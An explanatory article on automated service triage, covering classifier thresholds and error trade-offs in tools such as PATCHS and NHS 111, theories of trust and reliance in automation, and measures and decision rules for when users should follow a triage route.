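# Trust and appropriate reliance in automated service triage

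## How automated triage works and where the user stands

Automated service triage uses software to sort requests for help by urgency or type, so that each goes to a suitable service. Triage began in military medicine, where surgeons had to choose which of the wounded to treat first. Today hospitals and medical helplines use software to identify callers who need an ambulance, and emergency dispatchers use it to rank incidents. Welfare offices and company support desks use it to choose which cases a person will look at, and AI chat services use it to choose which model answers a message.

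A *triage classifier* is software that assigns each request a *route*, which is a destination or priority. *Under-triage* is a route less urgent or less expert than the case needs, such as a pharmacy visit for a heart attack. *Over-triage* is a route more urgent or more restrictive than the case needs, such as an ambulance for heartburn. The person who made the request must then decide whether to act on the route or question it, usually with very little information. *Reliance* is acting on the route when one could do otherwise. Whether reliance is sensible depends on which errors the classifier makes, how often it makes them, and how much say the person has, which for some people is none.

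### From a form to a route

PATCHS is an online form that patients use to send requests to their GP (family doctor) practice. In 2024 about 1,000 practices used it, roughly a fifth of those in England. Its maker, Spectra Analytics, offers an add-on called AI Triage. *Evaluating the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Triage in Online Consultations* (Brown, Peek and Kontopantelis, 2024) describes the add-on in enough detail to follow one request from start to finish. Brown declares that he is the company's part-time chief medical officer and a shareholder.

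Suppose a patient types "struglin for breth" into PATCHS. The software's classifier uses those words, the kind of request the patient chose (such as a new health problem or an administrative query), and the patient's age and sex. Spectra Analytics built the classifier from 43,998 earlier requests, using the urgency flags that practice staff had applied to them. Classifiers of this kind normally give each case a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be an emergency. They escalate requests that score at or above a threshold and leave the rest in the ordinary queue. PATCHS has three outputs: "emergency" if the patient could come to harm unless someone resolves the problem within 24 hours, "urgent" if the limit is 48 hours, and "routine" for everything else. The classifier can interpret the misspelled words, and it labels the breathless patient's request urgent or emergency.

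The practice's inbox normally runs from oldest to newest, but requests that the software predicts are emergencies get a red flag and jump to the top, with urgent requests under orange flags just below. The form on which staff record their own triage decision already contains the software's prediction, which they can change. If the prediction is "emergency", the patient immediately sees a message advising them to contact the emergency services. They can take the advice and cancel the request, or ignore it and submit the request at their own risk.

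The classifier has little information about the patient. In announcing a trial of a tool that also uses medical histories, the University of Oxford described current same-day triage as relying almost entirely on the symptoms patients report at the time. Someone whose medication suppresses their immune system but who mentions only a slight fever will get much the same score as anyone else with a slight fever.

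Some triage systems do not compute a score. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026) explains that NHS 111, the urgent-care phone line and website of England's National Health Service, runs on deterministic algorithms. The questions follow a largely linear series, and the same answers always lead to the same route. Such a system still has a threshold, which its designers set when they decided which answers would send an ambulance.

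### Two errors and one threshold

*Sensitivity* is the share of real emergencies that the classifier escalates, and *specificity* is the share of non-emergencies that it doesn't. A hypothetical service receives 1,000 contacts, of which 20 are emergencies, and its classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. The classifier escalates 18 of the 20 emergencies and misses 2. Of the other 980 contacts, it correctly classifies 784 as non-emergencies and needlessly escalates 196.

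The classifier flags 214 people as possible emergencies, and about one in twelve of them has an emergency. Of the 786 people it doesn't flag, 2 have one, or 1 in 393. Most people it flags are fine, but that doesn't make it a bad classifier. Emergencies are rare here, so even a modest error rate among the 980 people without one produces many more false alarms than the 18 emergencies it catches.

A better classifier could shrink both errors together. Moving the threshold of an existing classifier only exchanges one for the other, as in this continuation of the example:

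| Send up at a score of | Sensitivity | Specificity | Emergencies caught | Emergencies missed | Non-emergencies sent up | Non-emergencies sent down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 95% | 65% | 19 | 1 | 343 | 637 |
| 0.02 | 90% | 80% | 18 | 2 | 196 | 784 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 90% | 15 | 5 | 98 | 882 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.02 to 0.005 catches one more emergency but adds 147 needless escalations. Raising it from 0.02 to 0.05 escalates 98 fewer people but misses three more emergencies.

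The best line of the table depends on how much harm each error does. Suppose a missed emergency does *M* times as much harm as a needless escalation, and let *p* be the probability that a given contact is an emergency. Escalating the contact is worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than 1 − *p*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than 1/(*M* + 1). The threshold should therefore be 0.02 if a miss is 49 times as bad, and 0.005 if it is 199 times as bad. This assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities, which someone would have to check in a real system. Every threshold implies how many false alarms one missed emergency is worth, even if nobody at the service has explicitly chosen that number.

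In workshops, practice staff and patients told the developers of PATCHS that missing as few urgent and emergency cases as possible mattered most, so the developers tuned the classifier for a high true positive rate (sensitivity). Brown and colleagues report a rate of 84% on test data and 94% in later use, across 19,805 requests at 14 practices. These figures measure agreement with the labels that staff applied, not what later happened to the patients. They also come without a specificity. A classifier that flagged every request would have a true positive rate of 100%, so readers can't tell from the 94% how many routine requests also went to the top of the inbox.

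Research on medical triage in general has a similar gap. Ashour (2026) reviewed 27 comparative studies and found that symptom checkers for patients generally favour sensitivity over specificity. For hospital systems, researchers often report the "area under the curve", which is the probability that a randomly chosen emergency gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-emergency. Four studies of adult emergency departments gave a pooled value of 0.874, where 0.5 would be guessing. This is good ranking, but it summarises performance across all possible thresholds, and patients are triaged using only one. Ashour concludes that such values do not show that a system beats ordinary triage at clinically important thresholds, and finds that studies report performance at those thresholds incompletely.

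The same review projects that, per 10,000 emergency department visits, AI-assisted triage might miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses and produce 45 to 120 more false escalations. That would be three or four false alarms for each extra case found, far fewer than the 147 in the invented example. These projections depend on assumed thresholds and illness rates, and nobody has yet counted these outcomes in real patients.

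### What queues and staffing do to the threshold

The formula above treats the harm of a needless escalation as fixed. In practice it depends on who else is waiting.

Suppose the clinicians in the example can call back 150 people a day, and do so in order of arrival. With the threshold at 0.02, there are 214 people to call, so the clinicians reach only about 13 of the 18 emergencies that day. With the threshold at 0.05, there are 113 people to call, and the clinicians reach all of them, including 15 emergencies. The higher threshold escalates three fewer emergencies, but the clinicians reach about two more that day. A short-staffed service therefore has a reason to raise its threshold that is unrelated to how ill people are. Calling people back in order of score would remove this effect, which is a good argument for doing so.

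Opening hours can change where a request is routed even when the threshold stays the same. When PATCHS classes a request as urgent, it moves the request up the inbox if the practice is open, but advises the patient to contact NHS 111 if it is closed. NHS 111 has its own arrangements for busy periods. In NHS England's *IUCADC Data Quality Statement October 2023* (2023), a regional data supplier explained that its safety plan suspends one of the profiles in the directory of services during surges, and that escalation and booking arrangements reduce the number of cases its clinicians can check.

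Newer tools may factor in staffing directly. Shaw and colleagues list system capacity, along with the patient's request and medical record, among the data that AI triage can use. Such a tool could give a patient a less urgent route on a busy day than on a quiet one for the same symptoms, and the patient would have no way to tell.

According to Shaw and colleagues, NHS 111 may over-triage people when information is limited, to manage clinical risk. This protects the caller but moves work to the emergency department, where other patients wait longer.

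### Four positions

Two people can receive the same route from the same classifier and have quite different powers over it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, give a useful way to place them. Their model separates four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. Each function can have more or less automation, on a scale from level 1, where the human does everything, to level 10, where the computer acts and ignores the human. Triage occupies the upper part of that scale:

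- At level 4 the computer suggests one option.
- At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves.
- At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto the action before it happens.
- At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the human.
- At level 8 it informs the human only on request, and at level 9 only if its own program calls for it.

Staff in the first position receive a recommendation and may override it by replacing the classifier's route with another. A nurse who sees a suggested priority and then enters her own is at level 4. A receptionist using PATCHS is nearer level 6, because the software's answer is already in the form and stays there unless the receptionist changes it.

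At level 4, the next level, the user receives advice and decides what to do. For example, a person whose symptom checker recommends a pharmacist can still go to the hospital or stay home. The breathless patient who reads the PATCHS message about emergency services is also at this level.

In the third position, which is level 7, the system routes the user and then tells them. iatroX's *Rapid Health Smart Triage Review* (2026) describes a product for GP practices that assesses symptoms, sets the urgency and books the appointment without staff involvement. This is the company's claim about its own product, and it seems to conflict with Shaw and colleagues, who write that final decisions in AI-enabled triage remain, for now, subject to human review. If the claim is right, the patient learns of the route only after it has taken effect.

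In the fourth position, at level 8 or above, the system routes the user without telling them. This happens when a support line quietly moves a caller down the queue, or when ChatGPT passes a user's message to a different model in the background.

Parasuraman and his co-authors had in mind an operator working with a machine, such as a pilot or an air traffic controller. Triage involves at least two people, and the level of automation can differ between them for the same route. When PATCHS marks a request as urgent during opening hours, the receptionist sees the flag and can remove it. Brown and colleagues list no message to the patient in this case, so the patient moves up the inbox without knowing it. The patients who move down don't know either, and they are the ones who might have wanted to object. An assurance that "a human can always override the AI" may therefore be true of the receptionist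 but no help to the patient.

### AI triage at first contact with the NHS

NHS 111 received 19.9 million calls in the year to March 2026, according to NHS England's *NHS 111 and Integrated Urgent Care 2025/26* (2026), and a clinician or clinical adviser assessed 45% of the calls that went through triage. In the other 55%, a call handler routed the caller by working through the algorithm.

NHS England is rolling out an AI triage tool in the NHS App. According to its July 2026 statement, *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, the tool adapts its questions to the patient's answers. It then either directs the patient to a service, such as a GP appointment, a pharmacy, a hospital emergency department or self-care, or passes the information to clinicians so that they can prioritise patients. NHS England plans to reach more than 200,000 patients within twelve months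 and all users of the app by April 2028. Patients who don't like the tool can still contact their practice in the older ways.

Patients are in a different position when a clinician reviews the tool's output than when the tool sends them straight to a pharmacy. In the pilot described in HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits ahead of national roll-out* (2026), the tool produced a summary, a clinician reviewed it, and the practice then contacted the patient by phone or text message. Good results from that process would not automatically carry over to a tool that sends patients to a pharmacy without a clinician's review.

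NHS England has publicised a 29% fall in the number of people queuing on the phone at the pilot practice in Sussex, and says that patient satisfaction held steady. *The 29% AI miracle statistic* (2026), a post on the blog Trust the Evidence, describes the bloggers' complaints to the Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's statistics watchdog. According to the post, the regulator upheld the substance of two complaints and asked NHS England to clarify which intervention the figure measures, after the bloggers pointed out that AI call management was apparently already running in the baseline period. The post also reports that the regulator asked NHS England to identify the evidence behind the satisfaction claim, and that the calculation NHS England later released gives about 27.5%. Even with reliable figures on queues and satisfaction, a patient would not know how often the tool sends an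 emergency to the pharmacist.

The University of Oxford and the research institute RAND Europe are evaluating AI triage at first contact with the NHS. RAND Europe's *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS* explains that the evaluation is needed because practices already use these tools, while little evidence exists on how they use them, what works, for whom and in what setting. Shaw and colleagues, who lead the evaluation, add that most existing studies concern hospitals, and that work on first contact often discusses benefits that researchers expect but have not yet demonstrated. How the tools' rates of under-triage and over-triage compare with those of human staff still needs research. It is also unclear who would be responsible if a tool routed patients without human review.

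The protocol cites accuracy of about 48% to 90% for digital symptom checkers. Even the upper figure is hard to interpret alone, because accuracy combines the two errors. In the example of 1,000 contacts, software that classed every contact as a non-emergency would be 98% accurate but would miss all 20 emergencies. *Improving the Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Triage in Primary Care*, the University of Manchester's registration of a study now enrolling, acknowledges that researchers do not know how accurate the AI triage already in use is or whether it treats all patients fairly. The Oxford and RAND Europe team expects to finish at the end of January 2027, about halfway through the first year of the app's wider rollout.

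## Trust, reliance and calibration

Patients who can't find out how often a triage tool is wrong may decide whether to rely on it by how much they trust it. Much of the research on trust in machines follows *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable.

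People need to trust triage software only when they don't know whether a route is right and have something to lose if it is wrong. A patient with chest pain whose app recommends a pharmacist is in this position, because the patient can't tell heartburn from a heart attack and a mistake could be fatal.

### Trust, reliance and dependence

Some psychologists define trust as a willingness to take a risk on someone, and others as the risky act itself. Lee and See define it as an attitude, which comes before both in a sequence they take from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. People's beliefs about a system shape their attitude to it, their attitude shapes what they intend to do, and their intention leads to behaviour, in this case reliance, if circumstances allow.

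Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance because many other factors affect whether people rely on a system they trust. Operators who trust an automatic controller may have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Operators who are confident in their own skill tend to do the work by hand if they don't trust the controller much. The same happens in triage. A father may trust an app that tells him to go to hospital, but stay at home because nobody else can look after his children. His neighbour may think the app is useless and still follow its advice to see a pharmacist, because the pharmacy is next door. Counting visits would therefore misjudge how much each man trusts the app.

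Questionnaires are a weak guide to how much people actually rely on AI systems. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared how much participants said they relied on an AI system with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so the questionnaire answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in what people did. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier findings that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system giving it.

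Reliance also requires an alternative. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) distinguishes systems that advise people from systems that take over a task. People can accept or reject each piece of advice from the first kind, but they have to accept or reject the second kind as a whole. Some triage services don't offer even that choice. A caller in a low-priority queue may not know that a faster queue exists, and will then wait as patiently as a caller who trusts the software completely. This is *dependence*, which means that the caller is subject to the decision and has no practical alternative.

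A service can turn reliance into dependence without changing its software. If a GP practice offers both an online form and a phone line, patients who choose the form are relying on it. If the practice closes the phone line, more patients will use the form, and a manager looking at the figures could easily mistake the increase for growing trust.

### What people base their trust on

Lee and See describe three bases of trust. *Performance* is what the system does, including its record so far. *Process* is how it works and whether that suits the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as the designers intended.

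A patient could in principle know about the performance, process and purpose of PATCHS. Its reported sensitivity is information about performance, and the developers' decision to favour sensitivity is information about purpose. Information about process matters most to patients who are unlike the average one. For example, a patient on immune-suppressing drugs who knows that the classifier does not use medical histories has good reason to doubt a "routine" label, however good the classifier's overall record is.

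Factory operators learn how well a machine performs by using it every day, but a patient with a suspected heart attack may use a triage tool only once. Lee and See point out that new users often have no record of a system's performance but do have a clear statement of its purpose, so their trust starts with purpose. In an experiment they cite, operators who had read a description of an automatic system's purpose began with a high level of this kind of trust. New users of the triage tool in the NHS App are probably in a similar position, knowing little about it except that it comes from the NHS. Lee and See warn that trust with only one basis can be volatile. Wischnewski and colleagues go further, calling trust based on reputation or a human-like manner unwarranted because neither makes a system more reliable.

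### Whether software can be trusted at all

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trusting someone from merely relying on them. She argued that trust involves counting on another's goodwill, which leaves the person who trusts open to betrayal. Kant's neighbours only relied on him when they used his punctual habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed, because he had never undertaken to keep time for them.

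A triage classifier has no goodwill, so by Baier's test a patient can rely on it, as on a thermometer, but can't trust it. Lee and See's definition is looser. It requires only that the person expects help with their goals, and in that sense a patient can trust software. They accept that ideas such as loyalty and benevolence are hard to apply to automation because it has no intentions of its own, but they add that it embodies the intentions of its designers.

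Baier's kind of trust therefore makes more sense when directed at the organisation. Suppose a hospital is short of nurses and raises its threshold for calling patients back, then tells everyone below the new threshold that their symptoms are not serious. The software is working as the hospital configured it, but the patients still have a grievance against the hospital. Unlike software, a hospital can make a commitment to its patients and break it, even though it has no feelings of goodwill either.

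An error rate measures how well a classifier does its task, but a customer can learn almost nothing from it about why the company installed the classifier. A classifier can be very accurate at finding customers whom the company can safely keep away from its expensive staff. Lee and See define trust in relation to the goals of the person who trusts, so this accuracy gives a customer who wants a refund little reason to trust the classifier.

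### Calibration, resolution and specificity

*Calibration* is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of them. They connect these attitudes to two kinds of failure that Parasuraman and Riley described in 1997. *Misuse* is relying on automation inappropriately, usually by unknowingly violating an assumption it depends on. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and it ran aground. *Disuse* is rejecting automation that could have helped, as some paper mill operators did with automatic controllers. In triage, misuse of this kind is over-reliance on a route and disuse is under-reliance.

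Trust can be well calibrated on average and still be seriously wrong in particular cases. Suppose a classifier is right about 95% of adults and 65% of babies, and a mother uses it equally often for herself and her baby. She trusts it as she would any adviser that is right 80% of the time, which matches its overall record but is too little trust for herself and too much for the baby. Her trust lacks *resolution*, which is how finely a person's trust follows differences in what the system can do.

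Lee and See add *specificity*, which is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. In the earlier example of 1,000 contacts, the classifier's flags were usually false alarms, but its all-clears were almost always right. A person with high functional specificity would believe the two outputs to different degrees. Whether to act on them also depends on the harm a mistake would do, which the deference rule covers. High temporal specificity means that trust keeps up with changes over time, which is hard for a patient when a service can change its threshold overnight without telling anyone.

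Researchers have found calibration hard to measure. Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed 96 papers on attempts to improve it. The most common method was to give people systems of different reliability and check whether they trusted the more reliable ones more. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that this is only a relative measure, since people could pass the test while overtrusting every system. It is closer to a test of resolution. Eighteen papers instead compared people's behaviour with an ideal. In one, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images and could hand some to an automated aid. The experimenters used the aid's reliability to work out how many images it made sense to hand over. But participants who handed over too many might have wanted less work rather than overtrusted the aid.

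Only two of the 96 papers concerned medicine. Wischnewski and colleagues excluded other health papers because those researchers tried to increase trust regardless of what the system could do. If the system is a poor triage tool, increasing patients' trust in it makes their calibration worse.

### Why the share of advice followed is a poor measure

Researchers who study AI advice increasingly measure what people do with it. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of the field, reports that researchers used to focus on getting people to follow as much advice as possible. That goal became harder to defend as imperfect AI advisers became more common.

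The simplest measures count how often people follow advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) uses two. The *agreement fraction* is the share of all decisions that match the system's advice. The *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person then changed to the system's answer. The switch fraction improves on the agreement fraction because it leaves out cases where the person would have chosen the same answer anyway.

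Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right. Suppose a classifier routes 100 requests and gets 80 right. One receptionist accepts exactly those 80 and rejects the 20 wrong ones. Her colleague accepts 60 of the right routes and all 20 of the wrong ones. Both followed 80% of the advice, but the first made no mistakes and the second made 40.

### Two rates for appropriate reliance

Schemmer and colleagues (2023) proposed a measure that takes account of both the person's first answer and the quality of the advice. For them, appropriate reliance is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. To test it, an experimenter asks participants for an answer, shows them the AI's advice, and lets them answer again. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas, which come to this in words:

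- *Relative AI reliance* covers cases where the person's first answer was wrong and the advice was right. It is the share of these cases in which the person switched to the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers cases where the person's first answer was right and the advice was wrong. It is the share of these cases in which the person kept the right answer.

Suppose a participant reads 100 patient descriptions and decides whether each patient needs emergency care, first before seeing a classifier's route and then again after. She changes her answer only when the classifier's route differs from it.

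| Her first answer | Classifier's route | Cases | Her final answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 55 | 55 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 21 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **80** |

Her relative AI reliance is 21 out of 30, or 70%, and her relative self-reliance is 4 out of 10, or 40%. She is fairly good at switching to correct advice when her first answer is wrong, but rather bad at keeping a correct first answer when the advice is wrong. Her agreement fraction of 87% does not measure either ability.

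The two rates have to be read together, because a participant who always followed the classifier would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who ignored it would score the reverse. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) applied both rates to lay people using AI advice to decide whether a patient had a cold, influenza or dengue, a task quite close to self-triage.

### Good decisions with bad outcomes

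The participant's 40% suggests that she follows the classifier too readily. But her final answers were right in 80 cases, and the classifier alone was right in 85, so she would have done better by always following it. The same 100 cases seem to show both over-reliance and under-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, find this contradiction in published experiments. Teams of people and AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people should follow it more, but researchers attribute most of the loss to people accepting wrong advice.

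These measures can penalize a sensible decision because they judge it by how it turned out. Suppose the participant cannot distinguish the 30 disagreements in which the classifier is right from the 10 in which it is wrong. As far as she can tell, the classifier has a 75% chance of being right in each, so if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should follow it in all 40. Her relative self-reliance would then be 0%, and a researcher would record ten cases of over-reliance, although no other policy open to her would have been expected to do better. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this scoring *outcome-graded* and contrast it with *strategy-graded* reliance, which depends on whether following the advice was a sensible policy given how well the person and the AI could be expected to do.

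Guo and colleagues quantify the second idea. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. They then compare the person with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees both answers for the same cases and picks whichever is more likely to lead to a good outcome.

Suppose that 12 of the 40 disagreements concern patients on immune-suppressing drugs, which the case descriptions mention but the classifier doesn't use. The classifier is wrong in 8 of those 12 cases, and in only 2 of the other 28. A rational decision-maker who knew these frequencies would reject the classifier's route in the 12 drug cases and follow it in the rest. She would be right 34 times (8 + 26). She would reject four of the 30 correct routes and accept two of the 10 wrong ones, so she would score 87% for relative AI reliance and 80% for relative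 self-reliance. She could not have avoided those six errors with the information she had.

The participant was right in 25 of the 40 disagreements, nine fewer than the rational decision-maker. She followed the classifier 27 times, and the rational decision-maker followed it 28 times. A rational decision-maker who had to follow it exactly 27 times would still expect about 33 right answers. Guo and colleagues would therefore attribute roughly one of the nine lost cases to *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and the other eight to *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. To compare experiments, they divide each loss by what the rational decision-maker gains from looking at individual cases instead of always following the better of the two advisers. Here that gain is 34 − 30 = 4 cases.

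Reliance loss and discrimination loss are roughly the behavioural counterparts of poor calibration and poor resolution, and they call for different remedies. Telling the participant that the classifier is right 85% of the time would help her little, since she already follows it about as often as she should. She needs to know that the classifier doesn't account for the drugs.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which people answered law school admission questions with AI help. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, as the original researchers had suspected, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions. An experiment by Lai and Tan (2019) on spotting fake hotel reviews was a poor test of whether people and AI can do better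 together, because the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from consulting the participants' judgement.

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong only when people can use them to check the answer. A path drawn through a maze, for example, lets anyone check an AI's answer that the maze has a way out. But a list of the symptoms that led a classifier to suggest a pharmacist doesn't let a patient check whether their pain is a heart attack. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped anyone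 tell right advice from wrong. The overall score can rise just because people follow more advice and most of it is right.

Another advantage of the decision-theoretic approach for triage is that it can weight errors differently. Schemmer's two rates count a missed emergency and a wasted ambulance equally. Guo and colleagues measure losses in payoffs, so a researcher can make one error count 49 times as much as the other, and the rational decision-maker's choices change accordingly.

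The weakness of this approach is that its rational decision-maker knows more than most patients can. She sees the same case as the participant, but she also knows how often the classifier is wrong in cases of that kind, which few patients can find out. A large discrimination loss may therefore mean that people ignored useful information or that nobody gave them any, and the loss alone is not enough to tell which.

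The benchmark is also hard to estimate when every case is a unique piece of text, as most requests for help are. Calculating it directly from the experiment's data gives the rational decision-maker the benefit of hindsight, so Guo and colleagues also calculate a lower bound by grouping similar cases. Their model allows only two choices, the person's answer or the AI's, but a real patient can do something else, such as phoning a relative who is a nurse.

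### Measurement in 2026

Researchers have not settled on a measure of appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and sorted them into three approaches. Ten used what they call the traditional view, in which accepting wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting right advice is under-reliance, whatever the person first thought. Another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The remaining two used a "dominance" view, based on whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful. All three approaches grade decisions by their outcomes. Accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 studies. Eight studies reported agreement fractions and eight switch fractions, but Raees and Papangelis object that neither captures whether the reliance was appropriate.

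The approaches differ on the last row of the participant's table, the five cases where she and the classifier were both wrong. The traditional view counts these as over-reliance. Two of the more careful measures exclude them: Schemmer's rates, and the measure from Guo and colleagues, which defines reliance only for cases where the two answers differ. In triage, the cases where both are wrong may be the most dangerous. A man who wrongly thinks his chest pain is heartburn, and whose app gives the same answer, has no disagreement to resolve and may stop worrying.

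The people and tasks studied also differ from those in a real triage service. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, often crowd workers, and about half acknowledged this as a limitation. Seven used a simulated AI. Most tasks had a fixed right answer and only let people accept or reject the advice. Raees and Papangelis found little research on how reliance changes with repeated use, or on what happens when people can contest or alter the advice.

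Twenty of the studies asked participants for an answer before showing them the advice, as Schemmer's rates require. That step may change how people behave. Fogliato and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, in which some participants made their own prediction before seeing the AI's and others saw the AI's straight away. Guo and colleagues found that those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss.

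Triage services rarely ask users which route they would choose before showing them a recommendation. Receptionists using PATCHS see its prediction first, and patients using a symptom checker enter symptoms, not a proposed route. To calculate the two rates for its own users, a service would have to record what they thought before they saw the recommended route. It would also have to find out which routes were right, and often neither the service nor the patient finds out.

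## When a user should follow the route

Users have to decide whether to follow a route before they know if it is right, so they need a rule that compares the likely downsides of each choice, given what they know at the time.

Let *p* be the probability that the user has an emergency, *U* the cost of missing one (under-triage), and *O* the cost of an unneeded escalation (over-triage). Staying at home has an expected cost of *p* × *U*, and going to hospital has one of (1 − *p*) × *O*. By the same reasoning that set a service's threshold, the user should go when:

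*p* > *O* / (*O* + *U*)

As before, *M* is *U* divided by *O*, but here users can substitute their own values for *U* and *O*, which the service doesn't have. An unneeded trip takes up one patient's evening and loses another a day's pay. When a chat service sends a short tax question to its fastest model, the router can't detect that the user is about to file a return based on the answer.

### When the user has nothing to add

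If missing an emergency is 100 times as bad as an unneeded escalation, the user should escalate when *p* is above 1/101, or about 1%. In the example of 1,000 contacts, the classifier labels 786 people "not urgent", and 2 of them have an emergency. For them, *p* is about 0.25%, well below 1%, so they should follow the route. For the 214 people whom the classifier flags, *p* is about 8.4%, which is above 1%, so they should follow it too.

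Adding up the costs for all 1,000 people, in units of *O*, gives an idea of what the classifier is worth to them:

| What the 1,000 people do | Emergencies missed | Unneeded escalations | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody escalates | 20 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Everybody escalates | 0 | 980 | 980 |
| Everybody follows the route | 2 | 196 | 396 |

Without the classifier, each person would have a 2% chance of an emergency, which is above the 1% threshold, so all of them would have reason to go to hospital. The "not urgent" label makes it reasonable for 786 of them to stay at home.

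Few people could say whether a missed emergency is 60 or 100 times as bad as a wasted evening, but they rarely need to. With these error rates, someone with no information to add should follow whichever route the software recommends as long as *U* is between about 11 and 392 times *O*. Above 392, even a "not urgent" label leaves too much risk, and below 11, an urgent flag isn't worth acting on. A customer with a late parcel could easily be below 11. If he would spend half an hour on hold to the priority line, and leaving the problem in the ordinary queue would delay him two hours at worst, he can ignore software with these error rates when it urges him to ring.

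### Facts the classifier never received

Users often do have something to add. Suppose a woman with a slight fever takes a drug that suppresses her immune system, but the online form didn't ask about medication and she gets the "not urgent" label. Suppose also that among people with this label, half of those with an emergency take such a drug, ten times the 5% rate among the others. Then 1 of the 2 people with an emergency takes the drug, as do about 39 of the 784 without one. The woman is therefore one of about 40 people, 1 of whom has an emergency, so her *p* is about 2.5% and she should escalate.

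The same calculation is quicker with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't. A new fact multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more common the fact is in emergencies than in other cases. The woman's odds of an emergency start at 1 to 392, and a ratio of ten brings them to about 1 to 39. To reach the threshold odds of 1 to 100, she needs a fact with a ratio of about 3.9. A fact only twice as common in emergencies would raise her chance of an emergency to only about 0.5%, so she should still follow the route.

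She should not adjust her odds for a fact that the classifier has already used. Suppose that fever is four times as common in emergencies, and that she entered it on the form. If she now multiplies her odds by four because she has a fever, she gets 1 to 98, which is just above the threshold, and she goes to hospital. But the classifier already took the fever into account when it put her among the 786. Everyone else who entered a fever could make the same mistake, and they would then go to hospital whichever route the classifier gave them.

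However, a label contains less information than a score, and some people labelled "not urgent" only just missed the threshold. In the earlier table, 1 of the 148 people who score between 0.005 and 0.02 has an emergency, as does 1 of the 638 who score below 0.005. Someone in the first group would need a new fact with a ratio of only about 1.5, while someone in the second would need a ratio of about 6.4. A user who sees only the label can't tell which group she is in, though her fever makes the first a little more likely. A service that told people when their case was borderline would help them decide how much a new fact matters.

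A fact missing from the form can also overlap with the answers on it. If the form had asked about rheumatoid arthritis, the classifier might already have picked up part of the risk from the drug, since many people with that disease take such a drug. Only the part of the risk that the answers don't reflect is new information.

The opposite mistake is to assume that the software has all the information the user has. Lange (2025) thinks in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that this is a particular danger with AI, because people who have seen a system do well may assume it has already taken their reasons into account. He suggests giving the system the missing fact and asking for a new assessment. That is a good first step when the form has a place for the fact and the classifier can use it. If the classifier can't, the second answer will be the same as the first, and the user shouldn't take the repetition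 as confirmation.

### Broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl described the classic case of a prediction that leaves out an important fact in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A sociologist's equation gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Once the sociologist learns that the professor has just broken his leg, it would not be sensible to keep relying on the equation.

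The expected-cost rule gives the same answer. The odds that the professor goes out start at 9 to 1. If a newly broken leg is, say, 1,000 times as common among professors who stay in as among those who go out, the odds fall to 9 to 1,000. The case is so easy because the equation didn't account for broken legs, and a broken leg makes it almost certain that the professor will stay in. The triage system didn't account for the woman's drug either, but the drug is much weaker evidence, since 39 out of 40 people in her position don't have an emergency.

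The broken-leg exception applies to people who know a decisive fact the formula lacks, not to people who simply read the same evidence differently. Bishop and Trout's golden rule, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, is that statistical formulas given the same evidence as human experts predict at least as reliably, and usually more so. One of their examples is a formula that predicted the auction prices of mature Bordeaux better than expert wine tasters did. A patient who reconsiders her list of symptoms has even less reason than an expert to prefer her own reading to a good formula's. Only testing can show whether a particular triage classifier is a good formula.

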